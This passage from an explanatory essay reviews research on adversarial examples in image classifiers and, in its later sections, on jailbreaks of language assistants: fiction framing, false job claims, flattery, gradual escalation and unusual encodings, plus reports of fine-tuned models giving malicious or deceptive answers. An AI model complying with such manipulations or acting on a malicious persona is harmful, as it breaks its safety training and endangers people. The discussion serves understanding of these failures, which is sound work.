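After the first layer, a network works on activations rather than pixel values. Many researchers think it represents each feature it has learned, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store more than 20 features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. This works well when only a few features are active at a time, which is normally true because few photographs contain fur, wheels and feathers together.

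The cost is interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that a network reads off for feature *j* as

*aⱼ* + Σ *aᵢ* (*vⱼ* · *vᵢ*),

where *aⱼ* is the strength with which feature *j* is really present, *vⱼ* is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. The product *vⱼ* · *vᵢ* measures the overlap between two directions and is zero if they are at right angles. Everything in the sum is interference, a signal for feature *j* that comes from other features.

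The linear argument also applies to features in place of pixels. Suppose that a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions. The overlaps between features can't be smaller than about 0.2 on average (as a root mean square), so take each one to be 0.2 in size, with mixed signs. If a normal picture activates four other features at full strength, their interference with feature *j* partly cancels and typically comes to about 0.4. A network can learn to ignore interference of that size by setting a threshold. But if an attacker shifts all 99 other features by 0.05, each in the direction that increases feature *j*'s value, the shifts contribute only 0.01 each but add up to 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1, and the network treats feature *j* as fully present.

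Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that interference is a major cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. They began with a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct all 100. Researchers know exactly the features of such a network, so they can measure its superposition directly. They can also control superposition through the training data, because the network represents more features when each one is rarely present.

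Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks, varying how often each feature appeared in the data from always to a tenth of the time. They then attacked each network with changes a tenth the size of an average input. Vulnerability rose with the amount of superposition, apart from one unexplained dip where networks stored their features in opposite pairs.

To test the reverse direction, they trained new networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These networks resisted attacks better and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. In the toy networks, then, superposition and robustness each affect the other. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so robustness probably depends on which features overlap as well as how much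 they overlap.

Gorton and Lewis could repeat only half of this in a real image classifier, ResNet18, because nobody knows how to turn superposition up or down in such a network. They instead compared versions that other researchers had already trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. They estimated superposition indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features. This should be harder if more features overlap. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust versions, so robustness seems to reduce superposition in ResNet18. Whether superposition makes ResNet18 vulnerable remains untested.

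Attacks that took many steps activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last layer as clean pictures did, which fits their account. But single-step attacks activated hardly any more than clean pictures, and an attack that worked for some other reason might also activate extra features, so this measurement doesn't settle the matter.

Stevinson and colleagues tested a stricter prediction, that interference determines what a successful attack looks like. In small artificial networks, they calculated the most effective attack from the overlaps between the directions for different classes. They then ran a standard attack algorithm without giving it this information. The changes it found closely matched the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored 0.

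Interference may also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, which Szegedy and colleagues observed even for networks trained on separate sets of pictures. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the features in the training data occurred together. With unrelated features, each network learned a different arrangement of directions, and only 5% of attacks carried over. With strongly correlated features, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% carried over. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, so that no directions had to overlap, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

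Stevinson and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers, but it was strong only when they forced the classes to overlap. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack on these networks also changed the scores of classes it didn't target. For example, one that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the narrow layer had two dimensions for ten classes, side effects predicted from the overlaps between classes had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual ones. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes at the output therefore explains little about how attacks work on a network with enough dimensions, although features may still interfere in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for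 adversarial examples, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

An older result suggests that superposition is not the only cause of adversarial examples. Some of the classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues attacked in 2013 had no hidden layers. They computed scores for ten digits directly from 784 pixel values, so they had far more dimensions than classes and no need for superposition. Reducing one such classifier's accuracy to 0% took changes with an average size of 0.062, almost the same as the 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers. The linear argument explains this case, though superposition may add to the vulnerability of deeper networks.

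### How much of the space counts as "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all pictures that a network labels "cat" with high confidence, normally a probability above 0.9. Most of these pictures look nothing like cats. The researchers call such a set the network's perceptual manifold for a class. A manifold is a shape that may have fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room, and they wanted to know how many dimensions the "cat" manifold has.

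To find out, they started with pictures of pure random noise and adjusted each one until the network was more than 90% confident that it was a cat. They then measured in how many directions the resulting pictures varied. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …),

where each *λ* is the amount of variation along one direction. If the pictures vary equally in 3,072 directions, the ratio is 3,072, and if they vary in only one, it is 1. Variation of 4, 1 and 1 in three directions gives 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

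| Network | Dimensions of the input | Dimensions of a class, for the network | Dimensions of natural pictures of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

By a second measure, natural CIFAR-10 pictures have about 20 dimensions, which barely changes the contrast. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in the table matches the undefended network on the leaderboard in both clean and robust accuracy. People learn to trust this classifier on photographs that make up a tiny part of the images it confidently labels "cat". The goal-level description is accurate for those photographs, but almost all the other images in the region look like noise to a person.

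A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to nearly every point, so a photograph of a dog is never far from something that the network labels "cat". Salvatore and colleagues calculated this effect for a simplified region shaped like a stretched ball. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random picture to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as they raised the region's dimension from very low to the maximum.

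That model predicts the direction of the effect but understates its size. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 covers a squared distance of only about 3, which usually wouldn't reach even the largest of these simplified regions. Measurements on real networks are more convincing. Across 18 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, the squared distance from random noise to the region fell from about 600 where the dimension was lowest to nearly zero where it was highest. Distances from natural photographs were slightly shorter.

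Another prediction of the geometric account, that more robust networks should have regions of lower dimension, held in the same 18 networks. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the region for every class still had well over 1,000 dimensions, and the samples looked like noise. In one with 71%, a few samples were recognisable as a horse, a dog and a deer, and these came from regions with only 80 to 140 dimensions.

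However, the measurements of dimension and distance are probably not independent. The sampling starts from noise that varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny adjustment is enough to make the network label the noise "cat", the adjusted pictures will be spread out almost as widely as the noise was, so the measured dimension will be high *because* the distance is short. The link between dimension and robust accuracy is better evidence, since the leaderboard's scores come from separate attacks on real photographs.

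Salvatore and colleagues also found huge regions in CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches any piece of text, so forcing every picture into one of ten classes does not seem to be what causes them. Ordinary photographs of cats score about 0.3 against a simple description such as "an image of a cat". The researchers required a score of 0.6, and the pictures that reached it for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" still varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions and looked like noise. When they replaced the description with a meaningless string of letters, the region was just as large and its samples looked much the same. A very high score for "bedroom" is therefore poor evidence that CLIP has detected anything like a bedroom in the picture, because adjusted noise can match nonsense equally well.

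The geometric account does not explain why the regions are so large. Ordinary training may do nothing to prevent confident labels on inputs unlike the training pictures, but Salvatore and colleagues did not test this. They also did not show that a lower dimension makes a network robust. None of the developers of the 18 networks had tried to reduce the dimension, and adversarial training might lower it and improve robustness through separate mechanisms. To find out, someone would have to shrink the regions directly and then attack the network. Even if shrinking them made the network robust, the number of dimensions would not show which changes make the network label a particular picture of a dog "cat". Finding those changes still requires the network's weights, or experiments on the network itself or on one similar enough for attacks to carry over.

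## Whether a fooled classifier is making a mistake

When a classifier labels an altered photograph of a cat "dog", the goal-level prediction has failed. An attacker can produce such failures at will, so the predictor can't dismiss them as noise. If the network is responding to real evidence of a dog that people don't see in the alterations, its answer may be reasonable, and the predictor can explain it by revising the beliefs or goals attributed to the network. No such revision will make sense of the answer if the alterations contain no real evidence of a dog.

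Calling the answer a mistake also requires a standard of correctness. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that attackers design adversarial examples to cause mistakes, which is different from causing disagreement with people. For example, whether a number is prime has an objective answer, and a model that disagreed with a hurried person about it might well be right. For photographs, the paper treats people's label for the unaltered picture as correct, assuming that a small change can't turn a cat into a dog. An experiment published the following year made it less obvious that the network was simply wrong.

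### Patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks work because classifiers rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. They defined a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it is. Take a task with two classes, with *y* = +1 for cats and *y* = −1 for dogs, and rescale every feature so that it has an average of zero and a variance of one. A feature is useful if, for some *ρ* greater than zero,

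average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ *ρ*.

This means that cats tend to score higher than dogs. The feature is robustly useful if the same holds after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change *δ* to every picture, so that for some *γ* greater than zero

average of min *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≥ *γ*.

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying unaltered pictures but not for classifying pictures an attacker can alter. Suppose that ear shape and a faint texture both average 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, which gives each a usefulness of 0.5. If an attacker can shift the ear score by only 0.2, its usefulness under attack is still 0.3. If the attacker can shift the texture score by 2, its usefulness falls to −1.5 and it indicates the wrong class. A texture spread over thousands of pixels is easy to shift this far because many tiny changes add up. Ordinary training rewards accuracy on unaltered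 pictures, and both features improve that equally, so training doesn't push a network to rely on ears rather than the texture.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For each picture, they chose a new label at random, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it that label, and stored it under that label. A photograph that anyone would call a cat might therefore be labelled "ship". They trained a fresh network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. The network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, whereas it should have done no better than chance, or 10%, if the alterations had been meaningless.

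With random labels, altering a picture towards "ship" might also make it look very slightly more like a ship, and the fresh network could have learned from that. Ilyas and colleagues therefore made another training set in which the new label followed a fixed rule, so that every cat might be labelled "dog". A network that learned what cats look like from these pictures would call every normal cat a dog and score close to zero. A fresh network trained on this set still scored 43.7%.

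| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal pictures from nine ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with false labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

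Hidden patterns in the data would also explain why an attack on one network often fools another, since both can learn the same patterns from similar photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered pictures with the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by attacks on the original classifier.

### Repairing the attribution

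These results suggest a way to save the goal-level prediction. We assumed that "dog" means the same to the network as to us, but perhaps the network's label covers anything with the patterns that accompanied "dog" in training, and the visible shape of a dog is only one of them. The network can then still have the goal of applying each label where the evidence supports it. We would change only the belief we attribute to it, because the altered photograph now contains evidence of a "dog" in the network's sense. Our error would be like that of someone who finds a foreign speaker's use of a word absurd because they don't know what the word means.

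This repair also explains why the fresh networks succeed and why attacks carry over from one network to another. The hidden patterns also count as real in Dennett's sense. Recording which of ten classes a picture belongs to takes about 3.3 bits. If we already have the guess of a network that is right 63.3% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other nine classes, it takes only about 2.1 bits. That saves over a third, though it would take a very large number of pictures to save more bits than describing the network requires.

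The repair is much less useful to someone with a single photograph. A person can't see the hidden patterns, so they can't tell by looking whether the picture contains evidence of a dog. They could run the photograph through another network that has learned the same patterns, but then the prediction would come mostly from that network and little from the attributed belief.

The network's confidence is also a problem. Visible and hidden evidence nearly always agree in normal photographs, so the network gets little training in how to weigh them when they conflict, as they do in an attack. A rational agent with strong evidence for both "cat" and "dog" should be unsure, but classifiers often give the false label with high confidence. The network therefore handles conflicting evidence badly, even if we grant that it has its own concept of a dog.

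### Adversarial bugs

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that attacks might also succeed without using predictive patterns. Crawford and colleagues call such attacks adversarial bugs because the attacks exploit a quirk of one trained network.

To tell bugs from non-robust features, Crawford and colleagues compared networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Such networks usually learn much the same predictive patterns, but each should have its own quirks. For every network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different starting weights and averaged the copies' outputs. If an altered picture changes this average a lot, the attack has probably changed a pattern that all the networks use, but if the average barely changes, the attack has probably exploited a bug in the attacked network.

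They measured the movement with the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and divided it by the average distance between normal pictures of the two classes. A result of 1 means that the four copies' probabilities for the altered cat differ from those for the original as much as their probabilities for a normal dog do. A result near 0 means that the copies give both pictures nearly the same probabilities. Suppose the copies give normal cats a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and normal dogs the reverse. An attack that lowers "cat" from 90% to 80% scores about 0.16, and one that lowers it to 85% scores about 0.09.

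Crawford and colleagues also tested both kinds of adversarial example under mirroring, cropping, slight rotation and colour shifts. The network had been trained on images with these changes and had learned to ignore them. Of the adversarial pictures made with a standard attack, 95.1% kept their false label after the changes. The other pictures were made with an attack that fools one network while steering the four copies towards the true label, so that the pictures should not transfer. Only 3.9% of these kept their false label after the same changes, and 85.7% went back to the true one.

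This contrast makes it very hard to repair the prediction for a bug. If the network noticed something dog-like in the photograph of the cat, it should notice the same thing in a mirrored or slightly rotated copy, as it does with photographs of dogs. Since it usually doesn't, we would have to add that the cat looks like a dog only from one side and at one angle, and the next bug would need a different explanation. These are ad hoc repairs of the kind that Dennett warned against, and the predictor should drop the intentional stance. Bugs also fit his description of a short-circuit falsification, because nothing about the goal or the evidence would lead anyone to expect them.

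Training experiments support the same division. Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on pictures built not to transfer, then tested them on normal photographs. The networks scored 11.3% when the training labels were random and 7.8% when the labels followed the fixed rule. Both are close to chance, so these alterations carried almost no information about real cats and dogs.

How often a standard attack produces bugs depends on how much it is allowed to change the picture. The table includes only successful attacks, and an adversarial example counts as a bug if it scores below 0.10 on the ensemble measure.

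| Largest change to any value | Bugs, ordinary network | Bugs, adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

When only the smallest changes to a picture are allowed, most successful attacks on the ordinary network use bugs, but many attacks fail. At a limit of 1/255, the network still labelled 66.5% of the pictures correctly. At 8/255, the usual limit in robustness tests, nearly every successful attack on it used non-robust features. A standard attack makes whatever change affects the output most, and when larger changes are allowed, that usually means using a predictive pattern. But an attacker who wants bugs can still find them, as the pictures built not to transfer show.

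The percentages depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the share of bugs at 1/255 falls from 64.3% to 23.1%. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie on a continuum, and warn that the measure may fail where networks of the same design vary greatly between training runs. A pattern that only one of the networks had learned would also look like a bug.

Still, the two weaknesses seem to have different causes, since one can shrink without the other. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights that still perform well when changed slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but it did not make the network's features any harder to manipulate. An attacker still had to change values by only about three brightness levels on average, compared with thirteen for an adversarially trained network.

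### How much the hidden patterns amount to

A repair therefore remains possible for most successful attacks at the usual limit. How much the repair explains depends on what the network has learned. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides the task that produced them. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one with only a classifier's robust features and one with only its non-robust features, and trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels and taught a network to match different views of the same picture, to fill in missing patches, or to remove added noise.

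Each network's score is the accuracy of a simple classifier fitted to what the network had learned, divided by the accuracy after the same kind of training on normal pictures. In the worst of the four cases, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features scored 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. Similarly, attacks carried over well between different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same.

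The word "real" in that paper's title has a stricter meaning than it does for Dennett. For him, a pattern that helps predict labels is real even if it helps with nothing else. But the result does limit how rich a concept we can attribute to the network. A "concept of a dog" that helps a network choose labels but hardly helps it fill in a missing patch of a picture is thin, much like the beliefs of Dennett's thermostat.

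Li and colleagues also questioned a companion result from Ilyas and colleagues, who had found that ordinary training on pictures stripped of non-robust features makes a network fairly robust. That result suggested that the weakness comes from the data. Crawford and colleagues found that this protection disappears under stronger attacks. At 8/255, their network trained on such pictures had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks on it used non-robust features, so the network had apparently learned new ones from pictures that were supposed to contain none. The features a network treats as evidence therefore depend on how it processes pictures as well as on what the pictures contain.

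Hidden patterns may also be less strange than they look. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggested that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of things that people use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to accidents of the data set unrelated to the animal. A tiny change can disturb such a piece without affecting the animal's overall shape.

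To decide between these, Springer and colleagues trained networks on altered pictures with false labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt to keep only the features a robust classifier uses. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance. With random labels, they scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%. With labels set by the fixed rule, where any reliance on robust features should push accuracy below chance, they scored 11% to 14%. On nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%, they scored 24% to 31% with random labels and 22% to 24% with the fixed rule.

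The CIFAR-10 margins are small, especially with the fixed rule, but they are all in the same direction. If Springer and colleagues are right, some fooled classifiers resemble a person who sees a whisker and concludes "cat" without checking the rest of the animal. This behavior is easier to describe in terms of beliefs than a response to invisible textures is. It also revives the case for calling it a mistake, since the rest of the animal was there to check.

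### Artefacts and the purpose of a label

So far a pattern has counted either as evidence about the world or as a quirk of one network. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, added a third option, that some of these patterns are artefacts. An artefact is a regular, reproducible pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, gives reliable information about where the light came from, but the glowing discs were not in the scene. While working in Germany, Buckner regularly cycled through a forest where sunlight flickering between the trees set off the visual disturbance that accompanies a migraine. He had these disturbances nowhere else in Germany, so each one was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it was a product of his visual system and not a feature of the trees.

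Artefacts are dangerous mainly to people who don't know what causes them. A listener who has never heard of the Doppler effect may conclude that a train changes the note of its horn as it passes, while someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed. Buckner therefore wanted researchers to find out which network designs and training choices produce which non-robust features before deciding whether to trust them.

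The features that Ilyas and colleagues found could be artefacts, because their experiment passed every picture through a network first. Eric Wallace objected in a published comment that the new network might have picked up what the original classifier had learned from correct labels. Buckner reports that Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only non-robust features could have passed between the networks in that way. Their reply defends the claim that these features predict labels, but it doesn't establish that the features exist independently of how networks process pictures.

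Buckner proposed triangulation, a method from sociology, as one test. If several very different methods find the same pattern, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. By this standard the ensemble measure is a weak test, since its networks differ only in their starting weights and would share any artefact of their common design. When Li and colleagues varied the training method, non-robust features lost most of their usefulness. This is evidence that the features are artefacts, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a real pattern may be visible to only one kind of observer. For example, many animals have four types of colour receptor where most people have three, and they can see contrasts in a bird's plumage where we see a uniform dull colour.

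Buckner also argued that whether an artefact counts as an error depends on what we want to know. For example, engineers often approximate a signal by adding smooth waves together. If the signal jumps, the approximation overshoots there, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. In a heart recording, it could help someone timing the beats but seriously mislead someone measuring voltage to set a pacemaker.

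The same reasoning applies to the altered cat. "Dog" may be defensible if the task is to give the label that best fits the patterns in the training data, but it is wrong if the task is to identify the animal that was in front of the camera. Users nearly always want to know about the animal. A repair that changes the attributed concept can explain the network's answer without making it right for them.

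Buckner went further and argued that adversarial images usually have no correct label, because somebody generated them solely to make people and networks disagree. That seems too strong for altered photographs. If a camera recorded a real cat, changing each pixel by a few brightness levels doesn't change what it recorded. His argument works much better for synthetic patterns that depict nothing, where the network's only clear fault is giving a confident answer.

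### Whether people see what the network sees

For synthetic patterns of this kind, we could also revise the goal we attribute to the classifier, and predict that it will choose the label for whatever the picture most resembles. A classifier has to choose a label from its list even if none of them fits. People can think that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, but a classifier can't express the difference. Zhou and Firestone (2019) suggested in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that this explains many of the strange labels.

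Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can predict how a network labels adversarial images. In one experiment, participants saw 48 synthetic patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob that it called a bagel. For each pattern, they were shown the network's label and a random one from the same set, and guessed which the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, where chance is 50%, and 98% of the participants did better than chance. Most participants also beat chance in seven further experiments, which included altered digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner and three-dimensional objects. Zhou and Firestone did not test photographs with faint changes spread over every pixel, which they doubted people could decipher.

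The agreement is weaker than these results suggest. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that when participants had to choose among all 48 labels, they matched the network on only about 10% of the patterns. That is above the 2% expected by chance, but none of the 335 participants matched the network on half of the patterns. With altered digits, the agreement was 16%, compared with 11% by chance.

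Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or rough shape, so they ran an experiment with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. When the other three labels were random, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. When the other labels also suited the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, one pattern contained a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano, and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network was more than 99% confident in its answer when choosing among all 1,000 of its labels. With the revised goal, people can therefore narrow down the options, but they can seldom pick out the network's label from several plausible ones.

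Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes to photographs influence people directly. They showed 38 participants pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to stop further processing. Participants then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes were designed to fool ten networks, each fitted with a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. Pixels could change by up to 32 brightness levels, which is visible on a screen. As a control, the researchers added the same changes upside down, which damages the picture about as much but hardly affects a network.

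Participants made more errors on the adversarial pictures than on the controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points in what appears to be the same data. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on networks that weren't used to design them. Elsayed and colleagues also showed participants pictures for which both answer choices were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" with the choices "cat" and "dog". Participants chose the attacker's label more often than chance, so the changes did more than make the pictures harder to see.

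Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels. In three experiments with almost 400 participants each, people compared two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment the photograph showed something unrelated, so a participant might have to decide which of two versions of an omelette looked more like a cat. Across the three experiments, people chose the version that the networks scored higher roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Even changes of 2 levels had a small but reliable effect, with an average bias of about a fifth of the typical spread between participants (Cohen's *d* of 0.18 to 0.20).

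People therefore respond to some of the same faint patterns as networks, which fits the suggestion that non-robust features overlap with visible ones, but they don't share the network's failure. With changes of 2 levels in the omelette experiment, participants chose the attacker's version 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to design the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. When participants had to name what a single picture showed, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 levels.

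People may be vulnerable to adversarial examples that these experiments could not find. Nobody can calculate an attack from the connections in a human brain, so the researchers computed every attack on artificial networks and then tried it on people. Elsayed and colleagues therefore left two explanations open. Human vision may be more robust when it has time to process an image, perhaps because of its many feedback connections, or it may be as vulnerable as artificial networks, but to attacks that nobody can design.

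## Jailbreaks that a revised account of the assistant's goals can predict

Most jailbreaks are easier to understand than altered photographs because people can read them. After an assistant refuses a request, the user puts it in a story, claims to have a job that requires the answer, argues for it, or works up to it in small steps, and the assistant complies. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) notes that an adversarial example makes a network commit an error, whereas a jailbreak gets a model to do something it can do but its developers trained it to avoid.

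In all these cases we predicted that the assistant would refuse because it wants to avoid harm. The prediction failed, but we can usually repair it plausibly. If the request came as part of a story, the assistant may have believed that it was helping with fiction and that nobody would act on the answer. We would then expect it to write the scene but leave out technical detail that the story doesn't need. If the user claimed to be a security tester, the assistant may have taken the request for legitimate work, as it may have with the supposed nurse who asked about drug doses.

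Explaining why persuasion works seems to require attributing another goal to the assistant, since flattery gives no information about what the user will do with the answer. The assistant may want to be helpful or agreeable as well as safe, and flattery may make those goals outweigh safety. Gradual commitment, in which the user gets a mild answer first and then asks for stronger ones, might work because the assistant wants to stay consistent with what it has already written. Alternatively, the conversation may have shifted the assistant into a different persona with other goals.

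A small calculation shows how a predictor could tell such repairs apart. Suppose an assistant complies when the value of helping, *b*, is greater than the expected harm, *pc*, where *p* is the probability that the answer leads to harm and *c* is the size of that harm.

| Attribution | *b* | *p* | *c* | *p* × *c* | Response | If the user's story proves false | If the harm were ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
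| Usual assistant, plain request | 1 | 10% | 50 | 5 | refuses | – | refuses |
| New belief: the request is legitimate | 1 | 1% | 50 | 0.5 | complies | refuses | refuses |
| Second goal: pleasing the user | 6 | 10% | 50 | 5 | complies | complies | refuses |
| Different persona: indifferent to harm | 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 | complies | complies | complies |

The numbers are invented, and the comparison doesn't require the assistant to calculate anything. The first response is the same under all three repairs, which differ only in what should happen next.

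### Two explanations from 2023

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, competing objectives, is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns from far more text, and more varied text, than its safety training covers. It can therefore understand and answer some kinds of request that it never learned to refuse, such as requests in an unusual encoding.

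The researchers built attacks based on both ideas and tested them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading assistants. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests, and on over 96% of all the requests evaluated. One attack added harmless-looking instructions about the answer's form that made a refusal awkward. When the researchers reversed these instructions, the attack produced no forbidden content. A conflict of goals would explain this, because the instructions worked only when they discouraged refusing.

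However, an "objective" of training is not always a goal we can attribute to the assistant. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes this point with a comparison to evolution. Animals don't think about spreading their genes, and we don't use that goal to predict their behavior, even though one could describe every animal as pursuing it. Likewise, training a model to predict text doesn't make accurate prediction something the assistant wants. The competing-objectives explanation therefore lets us repair our account of the assistant's goals when the opposing objective is something like helpfulness. When an answer continues in a harmful direction only because such a text normally would, the explanation comes from the design stance.

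Mismatched generalisation is even harder to express in terms of goals. An agent that wants to avoid harm should refuse a harmful request in any format it understands. If an assistant answers one in an unfamiliar format, perhaps it understood enough to answer but failed to notice the harm. If that explanation fails, we can still say that the assistant only wants to avoid harm in requests that resemble its safety training. But we can't predict anything from this goal without knowing what that training contained, and using that knowledge means relying on the design stance. We also need the design stance to predict which harmless requests an assistant will refuse because they resemble harmful training examples.

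Researchers still use both ideas. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a prominent hypothesis but adds that the specific reasons for failure are still not well understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques. A single jailbreak may exploit both weaknesses. For example, a request for a story can appeal to the assistant's helpfulness and also be unlike anything in its refusal training, so its success doesn't show which weakness was responsible.

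### The assistant as a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) provides the basis for the remaining repair, that a different persona is answering. If the text a language model is continuing begins as a dialogue with a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such a character would say. As the conversation grows, it adds to the original description of the character and can override it. A user can therefore lead the model to play a quite different character, perhaps without meaning to.

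Shanahan and colleagues compared the model to an improvising performer who has not settled on a character. In a game of twenty questions, a model asked to think of an object answers each question consistently, but if the user regenerates its last response, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, because it never chose one. Similarly, many characters may fit a conversation so far, and each new message rules some of them out. On this view, a jailbreak brings out another character rather than the model's true self, because the underlying model has no true self or goals of its own.

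Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed the idea at Anthropic in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that a model learns to portray many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training on how to respond to users refines one of them, the Assistant. The model is like an author, and the Assistant is like a character in its story. We can sensibly discuss what a character wants even if we don't know what the author wants, or whether the author wants anything.

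Training the Assistant to give a certain answer to a prompt should make it more like the sort of person who would give that answer. For example, *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious or deceptive answers to half of a set of evaluation questions, while models trained on secure code gave none. Somebody who slips security holes into code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the malicious behavior did not extend to other questions, since writing such code on request only shows that someone follows instructions.

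Researchers discovered the original effect by accident, so the persona account explained it only afterwards. But the account also applies to training that nobody has tried. For example, Marks and colleagues predict that training an assistant to say it doesn't know its confidential instructions will make it more willing to lie in general, but training it to say it can't reveal them will not.

### Failures that the persona account predicts

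Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) represent the Assistant. They had each model play up to 275 roles and recorded its average activations in each. In all three models, the main variation in these activations was between roles similar to the usual assistant, such as consultants and reviewers, and fantastical ones, such as ghosts and bards. They then defined the assistant axis as the direction in activation space from the average role to the default Assistant.

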